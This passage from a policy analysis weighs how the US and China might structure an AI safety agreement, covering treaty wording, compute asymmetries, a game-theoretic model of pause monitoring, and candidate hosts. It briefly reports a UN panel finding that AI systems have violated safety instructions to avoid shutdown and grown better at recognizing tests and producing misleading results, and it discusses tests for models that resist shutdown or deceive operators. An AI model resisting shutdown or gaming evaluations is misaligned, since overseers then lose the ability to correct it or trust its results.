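The last change matters because Chinese companies twice omitted a promise to stop from their own safety commitments. The redraft asks only for a delay before release. Chinese regulators already require companies to file security assessments for some public AI services, so a delay for safety reasons wouldn't be a new idea. But a dangerous system can do damage before it is released, and a laboratory could comply with the redraft while internally running a system that had failed the test.

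The new version contains neither "safety" nor "security," so translators would not have to choose between them. It would still need a Chinese text of equal standing. "Resist being shut down" should be easy to translate, since Framework 2.0 already includes "one-click control." "Deceive its operators" needs more care, because testers would have to agree on whether a false answer was a lie or a mistake.

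### The trouble with a word nobody defines

Kimmel warns that an agreement means little if the parties define its terms differently. He thinks shared references to "controllability" or "reliability" may serve to protect users in one country and domestic technology in the other. His best example is the 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Both had signed the same words, but neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement didn't last. The redrafted sentence avoids part of that problem because a tester can observe an attempt to copy a file without having to judge anyone's intent.

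The White House says Beijing agreed to the term "super intelligence" in September 2026, but China left it out of its own statement, and neither government published a definition. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything, but the Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general.

Whether "SI" means AI or superintelligence hardly matters in the title of a dialogue, but it would matter a great deal in a rule. Bessent said that humans should be involved in any military decisions "that SI makes." If SI means AI, that covers targeting software already in service. If it means superintelligence, it may cover nothing that either military now has, so a government could keep the promise without changing any of its weapons.

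The planned incident channel faces the same risk. An official deciding whether to warn the other capital shouldn't first have to work out whether a runaway coding agent counts as "super." One line could prevent this by stating that "SI" in the English text and *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, refer to the same systems. Trump and Beijing could then each keep their preferred term.

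## Should both sides be bound by the same rules?

The redrafted sentence on testing gives both governments the same duty. This is easy to do for testing but harder for a limit on computing power, because the United States has about five times as much of it as China. A rule that treats the two countries the same in one respect will treat them differently in another, so a drafter has to decide which kind of equality matters. Identical rules of conduct are the easiest to defend in Beijing, while an identical freeze is among the hardest. Identical inspections can be much less equal than they appear.

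### Four versions of "the same"

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that the United States accounts for 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15 percent. The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025. Its 40 members include two Chinese and two American scientists, so neither government can easily dismiss the numbers as the other's propaganda. IPS News explains that the shares cover only known machines and assign each one to the country where it is located. They therefore leave out secret facilities, and chips that a Chinese company rents abroad don't count toward China's share.

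The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*), so the following arithmetic isn't theirs. If one unit is one percent of the present total, the United States has 75 units and China has 15.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze | 75 | 15 | 5 to 1 | 60 |
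| Each gives up 10 units | 65 | 5 | 13 to 1 | 60 |
| Each cuts by a third | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 | 40 |
| Neither may exceed 20 units | 20 | Up to 20 | 1 to 1 | 0 |

A freeze preserves both the ratio and the gap between American and Chinese compute, as one would expect from the containment argument. Cutting the same amount of compute from each country is worse for China, which would lose two thirds of its compute while the United States would lose 13 percent.

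The one-third cut is harder to judge. An American negotiator could call it generous, since the United States would give up 25 units and China only five. A Chinese negotiator could reply that China would still have a fifth as much compute as the United States. The Chinese reply seems stronger in a race to train the best model, because relative compute affects who advances faster. The absolute gap matters more if the concern is how many extra AI agents one country could use to attack the other's networks.

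The equal ceiling would cut US compute by 73 percent and let China's grow by a third. But China would gain little from that allowance if it can't get the chips. David Feith, who supports export controls, told Congress that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. China might take a long time to add the five extra units it is allowed, while the United States would have to switch off 55 at once. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to that without a severe scare first.

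### The same rules of conduct

A rule of conduct avoids much of this trouble because it applies to an act, whoever does it. If every model above some threshold must pass the same test before release, the country with more such models, for now the United States, does more testing. No country has to be named in the rule, and if China took the lead, the burden would shift to China without any change to the rule.

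The choice of threshold can still favor one side. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories, particularly startups, were short of compute. If the threshold is based on training compute, a laboratory that uses less might stay below it with a model just as dangerous as one above it, which would give American companies reason to object. A threshold based on what the model can do would treat the two models alike, but it is harder to measure and requires some testing before anyone knows whether the main test applies.

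A rule's content can also favor one side. A requirement that nobody be able to remove a model's safeguards after release would mostly affect companies that publish their weights, many of them Chinese, even though it sounds neutral. The danger may justify the requirement, but a drafter should be ready to show that they would still include it if the open-weight companies were American.

### Should the leader do more, or the developing country less?

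Another approach is to let duties vary with each country's position. "Differentiated responsibilities" can mean that the country with the most capable AI should do the most, because its models are the most likely to cause a catastrophe. It can also mean that a developing country should do less, because it still has to catch up in income and technology.

Under both readings, the United States currently owes more than China. China would owe more than any country except the United States if duties grow with capability, but it might owe nothing if developing countries are exempt. If Chinese models took the lead, the heaviest duties would move to China under the first reading and stay with the United States under the second.

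China has some basis for claiming the exemption, since the American advantage in compute is about 20 to 1 per person, compared with 5 to 1 overall. But a catastrophe depends on what a system can do, and a country's chips per person are a poor measure of that. The claim would also fit poorly with the Chinese foreign ministry's description of China as a major AI power with a shared responsibility.

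Duties based on capability are therefore the better choice for catastrophic risk. They are also more credible to Americans, who would otherwise suspect that China meant to keep its exemption after catching up.

### What older treaties suggest

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful example of unequal duties. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person got ten extra years to comply. Rich countries gave up CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries, including China, did so by 2010. The exemption worked partly because it was temporary and every country eventually had to meet the same limit.

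A ten-year exemption like the one in the ozone rules would be far too long for AI. Chinese models are perhaps eight months behind American ones, so China could overtake the United States and then develop without limits for most of a decade. Countries that adopted the ozone rules late did their damage gradually, whereas one exempt AI laboratory might cause a catastrophe with a single model. A capability threshold would give China a more sensible delay, since a country eight months behind would reach it about eight months later.

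In climate diplomacy, an exemption with no obvious end helped keep the United States out of a treaty. The 1992 UN climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities," and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission cuts only for a list of developed countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any such treaty unless developing countries also took on commitments, and the United States never ratified it. Within about a decade, China became the largest annual emitter, still without a binding cut. The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced the two lists with pledges that each country wrote for itself, which brought broad participation but weaker obligations.

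An AI agreement that listed China as "developing" could go out of date even faster than a climate agreement that did the same. But past conduct matters less for AI than for climate. Carbon dioxide emitted a century ago is still warming the planet, so there is a case for holding countries responsible for their past emissions. The danger from AI comes mainly from models that nobody has built yet, so an American duty to do more is easier to justify by what American companies can do now than by what they did in the past.

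The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the precedent for setting unequal numerical limits. It limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but settled for 60, and American codebreakers had read the instructions that allowed its delegates to accept the lower figure. In return for accepting it, Japan got an American and British promise not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific.

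Japan accepted second place but came to resent it. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and in the talks that followed it demanded a "common upper limit," meaning the same ceiling for everyone. The other two refused, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. A ratio of 5 to 1 in compute would be much harsher than 5 to 3, and China would probably object sooner than Japan, which took 12 years. Compliance would also be harder to check. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the naval treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name. Governments could list data centers in the same way, but to scrap a model they would have to find every copy.

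Equal ceilings have worked between countries with roughly equal arsenals. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Its successor, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. When the first Trump administration pressed China to join such limits, a Chinese official said China would gladly take part if the United States came down to China's level.

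China then had a few hundred warheads at most, so a ceiling of 1,550 would have let it expand its arsenal several times over, but it still refused. One likely reason is that nuclear treaties come with inspections and data exchanges, and a small arsenal survives partly because the enemy doesn't know where all the weapons are. A generous ceiling may therefore fail to persuade a country that objects to being inspected.

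A few hundred nuclear warheads were enough to deter an attack, so China could have security without matching the United States or signing an agreement. With AI, nobody knows how much would be enough. A deal that kept the United States from getting far ahead might therefore give China security it can't get alone.

### What being behind does to a pause

Even an identical pause affects the leader and the follower differently. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modeled two rivals who stop improving their AI but keep accumulating chips.

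In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets close. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, and the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

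months, where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan's main example lets research speed up as compute grows and models improve. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. It needs 12 months to draw level with a leader that has stopped, twice its original lag, because there is less and less left to copy.

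Now suppose both sides have stopped and the follower secretly restarts. Compute doubles every six months in the example, so a secret program that begins later has more chips and needs less time to catch up, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. The leader therefore has less time to find out and respond.

| When the follower secretly restarts | Months until it catches up | Monitoring needed to deter it |
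|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| Month 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| Month 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The last column is the rate at which monitors would find a secret program, in findings per month. Gan derives it from what each country stands to gain. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that succeeds 3.2. If monitors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating doesn't pay as long as the monitoring rate is at least

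ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w,

where w is the number of months available to respond. Each country gains 1.5 from restraint and pays 27 for each unit of monitoring, so neither will buy more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The monitoring needed reaches that limit when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, at least one country would rather race than pay. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, and doubling it means that the agreement can't start at all.

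These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the values of winning and losing without evidence to guide them, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from another group's scenario. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a disaster, even though in the main example the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting on schedule. Deterrence is also weaker than it sounds, because a secret advance still has a 68 percent chance of succeeding at the minimum level of monitoring. The follower holds back only because the possible gain doesn't justify the risk.

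The model is more useful for what it implies about a party that is behind. The follower in the main example is much weaker than China. On its own, it does as much research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce, whereas the UN panel's figures put China's compute at 20 percent of the American total. Gan also tries a follower whose research is equivalent to about 18 percent. That follower catches up in 7.6 months, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. The comparison with China is rough, because the panel counted all large AI supercomputers and not just those used for research. Still, the result suggests that the main example is too optimistic about a pause between the United States and China, unless monitoring gets cheaper.

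The equal ceiling has the same problem, but worse. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The rule that best answers the charge of containment is therefore one of the hardest to enforce. However, a ceiling on total compute would stop the growth that makes the window shrink, an advantage Gan doesn't model. The time to respond would be short from the start but wouldn't keep getting shorter.

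A follower that expects to lose an open race is also more tempted to cheat. It gains less from a pause that preserves its weak position, but would gain as much as before from a successful secret advance. In Gan's example, the two countries expect equal shares of control after a race. The agreement lasts until month 10.8 if the leader expects 55 percent instead, and until month 25.7 if the follower does. Better terms for China could therefore also protect the United States, because China would have more to lose.

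Beijing would worry more about American cheating, which the main example barely covers. Gan assumes that China's counterpart in the model always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4, and the risk of the leader cheating determines how much monitoring both sides need. In that case, American drafters would be targeting the wrong country if they designed inspections mainly to catch China.

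### Comparing the drafts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes some of the strictest rules. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so developers in both countries would have to stop doing training runs as large as ones they have already completed. That makes the limit much harder to portray as aimed at China than one that only American companies had passed.

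Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI," which seems a little too pessimistic. Existing models would stay in use, and the training limits would not equalize the two sides' chip supplies, so the United States would keep its better models and have far more hardware to run them on. Losing the chance to extend its lead would be a large sacrifice, but a Chinese reader could fairly point out that the present lead would remain.

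The same draft gives the United States and China the only initial seats on its governing council, each with a veto. The treaty text from If Anyone Builds It has the same limits on training but a council of 15 members with one vote each. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, Britain and France, and a simple majority can order a surprise inspection. China could therefore be outvoted on the question it cares about most. The two-country council avoids this, but it must approve surprise inspections by consensus, so a country suspected of cheating could apparently block an inspection of itself.

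Plan A, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the two countries make a deal in 2029, keep improving their models under supervision, pause in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Until the pause, the same rising ceiling on capability applies to both.

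The leader has to wait at the ceiling, which is probably the best answer in any of the drafts to the claim that an agreement would freeze China in second place. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China would welcome "an enforced tie" because it is losing the race.

But equally capable AI systems wouldn't make the two countries equally powerful. With five times the compute, the United States could run roughly five times as many copies of an equally capable system. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Plan A responds by confining the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor, which would bring foreign inspectors into much more than data centers.

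The plan is also vague about who decides when the ceiling rises. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has detailed rules for monitoring but no decision procedures. "The same rate for both" doesn't specify what the rate should be, and Washington and Beijing would probably disagree about it whenever one of them was closer to the ceiling.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scenario in which the leading country carries nearly the whole burden. An American company builds an AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China, afraid of facing a superintelligent adversary, threatens war. To avoid war, the two governments agree that China may verify that American development is moving slowly. Inspectors pay little attention to China because it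 has little compute. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

The scenario is meant as a plausible story rather than a proposal, and its fictional breakthrough is set in early 2026. The arrangement is appealing because it sends inspectors where the danger is, but it assumes that the other country is too far behind to matter. A country with 15 percent of the largest systems' compute and AI models several months behind could use a one-sided slowdown to catch up unobserved, and it might not need long, judging by Gan's model. Washington would also regard an agreement made under threat of war as blackmail. Monitoring mainly the United States might make sense if China had almost no advanced chips, but that isn't the case today.

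Some Western designs are unequal in the opposite direction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies that would continue to keep China from competing at the frontier by restricting its access to chips. It suggests that this partnership could also become the main site for monitoring and verification. A Chinese official could accurately call that containment, and giving the partnership a safety role would make every other monitoring proposal look more suspicious.

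### Why equal inspection can be an unequal burden

An agreement could give both countries the same right to inspect and still leave one of them more exposed. The United States has about five times as much compute as China, so ten visits a year to each country would cover a much larger share of China's compute. If the number of visits instead depends on how much compute each country has, the United States would receive about five times as many, and Americans may ask why they are under more suspicion. Proportional visits are fairer if the purpose is to find a dangerous training run, because there is more hardware to check in the United States.

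Equal accuracy is misleading for a similar reason. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. If that held in both countries, the United States could be hiding 1.1 of its 75 units and China only 0.2 of its 15. The missing American chips would amount to 7.5 percent of China's stock. To leave both with the same amount of hidden compute, inspectors would have to find 99.7 percent of the chips in the United States. A drafter who wants equal protection should therefore limit hidden compute in absolute terms rather than as a percentage.

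Inspections would also expose the two sides to different risks. An American laboratory has more to lose if a visitor learns how it trains its best models, since a Chinese laboratory could use the knowledge to catch up. China may have more to lose from a full inventory of its chips. Some could be smuggled, and Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips often lack the records needed to trace them. China would have to either declare these chips, which would give Washington evidence of sanctions-busting, or leave them out and break the agreement on the first day. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would help, but it would also reward the smugglers.

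Proving compliance is also difficult, because a government can open a declared data center to inspectors but can't show that it has no secret ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the main challenges of checking an AI agreement. The problem affects both countries, but it may be worse for whichever one the other trusts less, because an empty warehouse that would reassure a trusting government will make a suspicious one wonder where the chips went.

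Gan's model counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the harm from exposing secrets, which could be enough to prevent an agreement. An agreement has to satisfy whichever country gains least relative to its costs. Suppose exposure doubled the cost of monitoring for China alone. By the same formula, China would accept monitoring at a rate of at most 0.028, less than the 0.032 needed on the first day. The agreement would fail even though both countries faced identical inspections and the United States accepted them.

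Less intrusive methods would reduce how much each side has to reveal. Scher and Thiergart contrast security cameras, which reveal relatively little, with re-running part of a company's work to check what it did, which can reveal a great deal. Each country could also regulate its own companies while the other checked the results. Plan A takes this approach, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarizes an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors. But Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both sides would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and the other's promise not to use the visits for spying. If American companies made the equipment, China would have to take more on trust than the United States would. Designing it jointly and letting both sides take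 random devices apart would reduce that imbalance.

Military data centers are the hardest case. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let rivals into them or into classified research programs, even if nothing forbidden is happening there. Exempting such sites in both countries would be symmetrical and fairly easy to agree on, but either government could then use them to hide a secret training run. A narrower exemption, covering only a small, fixed number of chips in each country, would protect some secrets and limit what either side could hide, but inspectors would still need a way to count chips in buildings they couldn't enter.

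## Who should host the talks?

No single country or organization looks right for both hosting the negotiations and employing any inspectors an agreement requires. The United States and China can host each other for the negotiations, as they did in 2026, and a UN panel can supply scientific evidence that neither government wrote. Third countries are most useful for unofficial meetings. No existing organization could check compliance in a way both governments would trust.

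### Four jobs for a host

Hosting covers at least four jobs:

- offering a room, with the visas and security that go with it;
- running the agenda, which often includes drafting the closing statement;
- supplying evidence that neither side can dismiss as the other's propaganda;
- checking that the parties keep their promises.

A small country with a good conference center can host meetings without AI expertise. Inspecting data centers takes engineers and a legal right to enter. The candidates for host include two rival groups, the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and the US-led Pax Silica, and the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023.

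| Host | Room | Agenda | Evidence | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments in turn | Good | Good, if they prepare it together | Poor, since each doubts the other | Possible, but needs access that neither has offered |
| United Nations | Good for large meetings | Poor for catastrophic risk | Good on general science | No mandate and few experts |
| WAICO | Good for its members | China would have the most influence | No record yet | Washington wouldn't trust it |
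| Pax Silica | Good for its members | The United States has the most influence | Not its purpose | Beijing wouldn't trust it |
| AI summits | Good | Changes with each host | Fair | None |
| Neutral states and private conveners | Good, especially for experts | Good for unofficial talks | Fair | None yet, though a neutral state could house inspectors |

In 2026 American and Chinese leaders or senior officials discussed AI in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen. Taking turns as host is easy to defend in both capitals, because neither country is always the guest. Its weakness showed after the Shenzhen meeting, when Bessent described an agreement on military decisions that China's readout didn't mention. A neutral secretary could have recorded what Trump and Xi agreed, although leaders may prefer not to have a record.

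### Why Beijing likes the UN and Washington doesn't

China prefers the UN partly because most UN members are developing countries, and China often speaks alongside them. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* argues that rules based on international consensus would dilute American influence over AI. It also quotes China's warning that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations."

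The UN also gives China an audience for its complaints about chips. According to the UN transcript of a Security Council debate on September 24, 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu supported a central role for the UN and, in the same speech, attacked "high fences around a small yard," a phrase for American technology controls. An American negotiator would have little reason to want to discuss AI accidents in that setting.

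Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke next and rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI," according to Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also called "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation, so he was objecting to the subject as well as the venue. A year later Bessent was discussing runaway AI agents with China, which suggests that the objection to the subject has weakened. The U.S. government still objects to the venue, and in a statement on disarmament it described efforts to control AI through the UN as "counterproductive."

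A month before Kratsios spoke, the UN General Assembly had created two bodies, neither of which can control anything. One is the scientific panel that estimated each country's share of computing power. It only summarizes research. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the Dialogue to two days a year and describes it as a place to "discuss international cooperation" and share lessons.

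The United States still opposed both bodies. It had let the Assembly create them by consensus, but in February 2026 it demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence." The Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did China and Russia. A Chinese diplomat could therefore present the UN as the mainstream choice and the United States as the exception.

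### What happened in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. According to Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026), Strickland argued for adopting AI widely and for treating industry as a full partner, on the grounds that companies often understand the technology better than governments do.

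The United States had skipped the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, so her presence was a small change, but it is weak evidence of a change in policy. Five months before she attended, Kratsios had gone to an AI summit in New Delhi with two under secretaries, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he complained that the UN Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear." Washington was willing to send senior people to an international meeting on AI, particularly one where they could promote American exports, but it sent a less senior official to the UN.

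The Dialogue has a different problem as a forum for catastrophic risk. Before the meeting, the organizers asked governments, companies, researchers and other groups for their priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others ranked safety first. Capacity-building is a reasonable priority for a government with few AI engineers and no frontier developer. But a treaty would need governments' agreement, and they would probably want to spend much of the time on capacity-building instead of catastrophic risk.

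After the vote in February, China's representative urged the scientific panel to make capacity-building a "core issue." The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting, and loss of control is not among them. The four areas are AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

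The terms of reference also exclude military AI, so the Dialogue cannot cover the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons or the agreement on military decisions that Bessent announced after Shenzhen. A proposal that builds on either needs a different host.

### Evidence from a panel that Washington opposed

The scientific panel is more useful than the Dialogue for catastrophic risk. The rules allow at most two members of any nationality, so neither Americans nor Chinese can dominate it. All members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

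In its July 2026 report, the United Nations panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already break them. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognizing tests and producing misleading results. These findings would make a good preamble to a proposal on testing, because two Chinese scientists helped produce them. But panel members don't have to endorse every point, so a negotiator can't assume that the two scientists agree with any particular sentence.

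A page from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance describes the report as independent, scientific and "non-politicized." The United States objected in February to the panel's existence and mandate, before the panel had published anything. An American official could therefore cite a finding without conceding that the UN should govern AI.

The panel reviews existing research and has no power to inspect a laboratory, so it can't do much when the two governments disagree about a specific event. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese bank and an American company called it an accident, the panel could explain how often such failures occur, but it couldn't examine the company's records. The United Nations (2026) announced that the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and the members' terms end in February 2029.

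Other UN evidence may look less neutral to Americans. In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards, adopted a standard for testing foundation models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that a state-backed Chinese institute leads an effort to build a shared testing system around such standards. Whoever writes a benchmark helps decide what counts as safe. China earned much of this influence by taking part, and American companies could do the same. Until they do, Washington may regard a UN test as Chinese.

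### An atomic energy agency for AI?

The usual model for an international inspector is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. R. David Edelman told Brookings that he heard the idea of an "IAEA for AI" in the corridors of a UN conference in Geneva in mid-2026. He found it clear and powerful but doubted that it would transfer well. Governments had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and normally have no seat in an intergovernmental body. International organizations may also adapt to the technology even more slowly than national governments.

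Staffing would be harder still. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Many of the best-qualified inspectors would have to be current or former employees of American and Chinese companies, and each government would suspect the other's nationals of spying. An agency could train its own inspectors, but that would take years. If a dispute reached the Security Council, either country could veto a resolution against itself.

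Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the ITU, a UN agency, said at a Geneva panel that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the present political climate, Stokel-Walker reports. In June 2026 US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance," but he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the administration hadn't yet decided how to proceed.

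### WAICO and Pax Silica

On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to establish WAICO, which will be based in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair," and to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

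Americans have no reason to object to those aims, but that helps very little, because they could distrust a Chinese proposal for the same reasons that China could read an American one as containment. China proposed WAICO and hosts it, and Chinese developers stand to gain if other countries adopt standards that suit their models. An American official could accept that Chinese scientists sincerely fear AI accidents and still expect WAICO to serve Chinese interests. Under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, officials are also supposed to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, so a risk proposal launched through WAICO would meet resistance in Washington before officials there had read it.

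WAICO's membership would add to the doubts. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. They saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments, though that judgment may be premature because the organization was only a week old then. WAICO could still help spread a rule that Beijing and Washington had already agreed on, since its members may be more willing to hear it from China.

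Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. A Chinese reader would find it hard not to see containment in a US-led group that is organized around chips, excludes China and has Taiwan's support. Pax Silica was never meant to host talks on AI accidents, and an American drafter should keep it out of any proposal for such talks. Even a line inviting its members to "support implementation" could lead Beijing to reject the proposal.

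A country can apparently belong to both groups, since Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement and joined Pax Silica. Kazakhstan also hosted two rounds of the Iran nuclear talks in Almaty in 2013. Each government would have some reason to keep such a host friendly, though belonging to both groups does not guarantee impartiality.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits are easier for both countries to attend because they have no permanent headquarters or members. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China despite objections from some British politicians.

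| Summit | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed the declaration | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Joined the ministers' session but didn't sign their statement | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed the declaration | Declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed the declaration | Endorsed |

The United States and China have both signed two of the four summit texts, under a different US president each time. All four texts were non-binding, so they offer little evidence of whether a summit could produce a binding rule. They do show that the United States will sign a multilateral text on AI even while rejecting "global governance," as it did at the New Delhi summit.

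Summits are less reliable at staying on one subject. The first was about safety, the Paris one about "action" and the New Delhi one about "impact." Kratsios welcomed the change in his New Delhi speech, though he doubted it was more than cosmetic. Each host chooses the theme and wants its own industries to benefit. If a proposal on catastrophic risk depended on the summits, its supporters would have to get it back on the agenda every year or so.

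Russia has attacked the AI summits more harshly than China has. At the September 2025 Security Council debate, its delegate complained that the organizers of the Seoul meeting hadn't invited most developing countries, and named Bletchley and Paris as similar examples. China attended all three, so its objection to exclusive groups seems less of an obstacle when it is invited.

### What a neutral country can offer

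The best argument for a third country is that travel there may be safer and easier for participants. An American expert visiting China may worry about an exit ban, which stops a foreigner from leaving. A Chinese scientist may not get a US visa, or may be questioned at the airport. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid trips to the United States. Officials on government business have diplomatic protection, but company engineers do not, and engineers are often the people who understand how a model failed.

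Several unofficial meetings have taken place on neutral ground:

- **Switzerland:** In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization, convened the meetings.
- **Switzerland again:** At the Geneva conference where Edelman spoke in 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute put him on stage with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian. This was a public event about their dialogue rather than a session of it.
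- **Thailand and the United Arab Emirates:** American and Chinese experts discussed military AI in Thailand in 2024, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group met in Dubai in 2025.
- **Singapore:** The government hosts the conference behind the Singapore Consensus, but a large scientific meeting provides little evidence about Singapore as a host for bilateral talks.

In 2021 the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation group based in Geneva, published a draft code of conduct for military AI after two years of consultations among Chinese, American and other scholars. A convener like this can prepare the agenda and keep the draft between meetings, and neither government has to admit that it asked for a draft. But private conveners depend on donors, and a Chinese participant will want to know who the donors are.

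The only official US–China talks on AI held in a neutral country, in Geneva in 2024, were among the least productive, though more because of poor preparation than the venue. Talks in the US and China in 2026 got further, probably because more senior officials took part.

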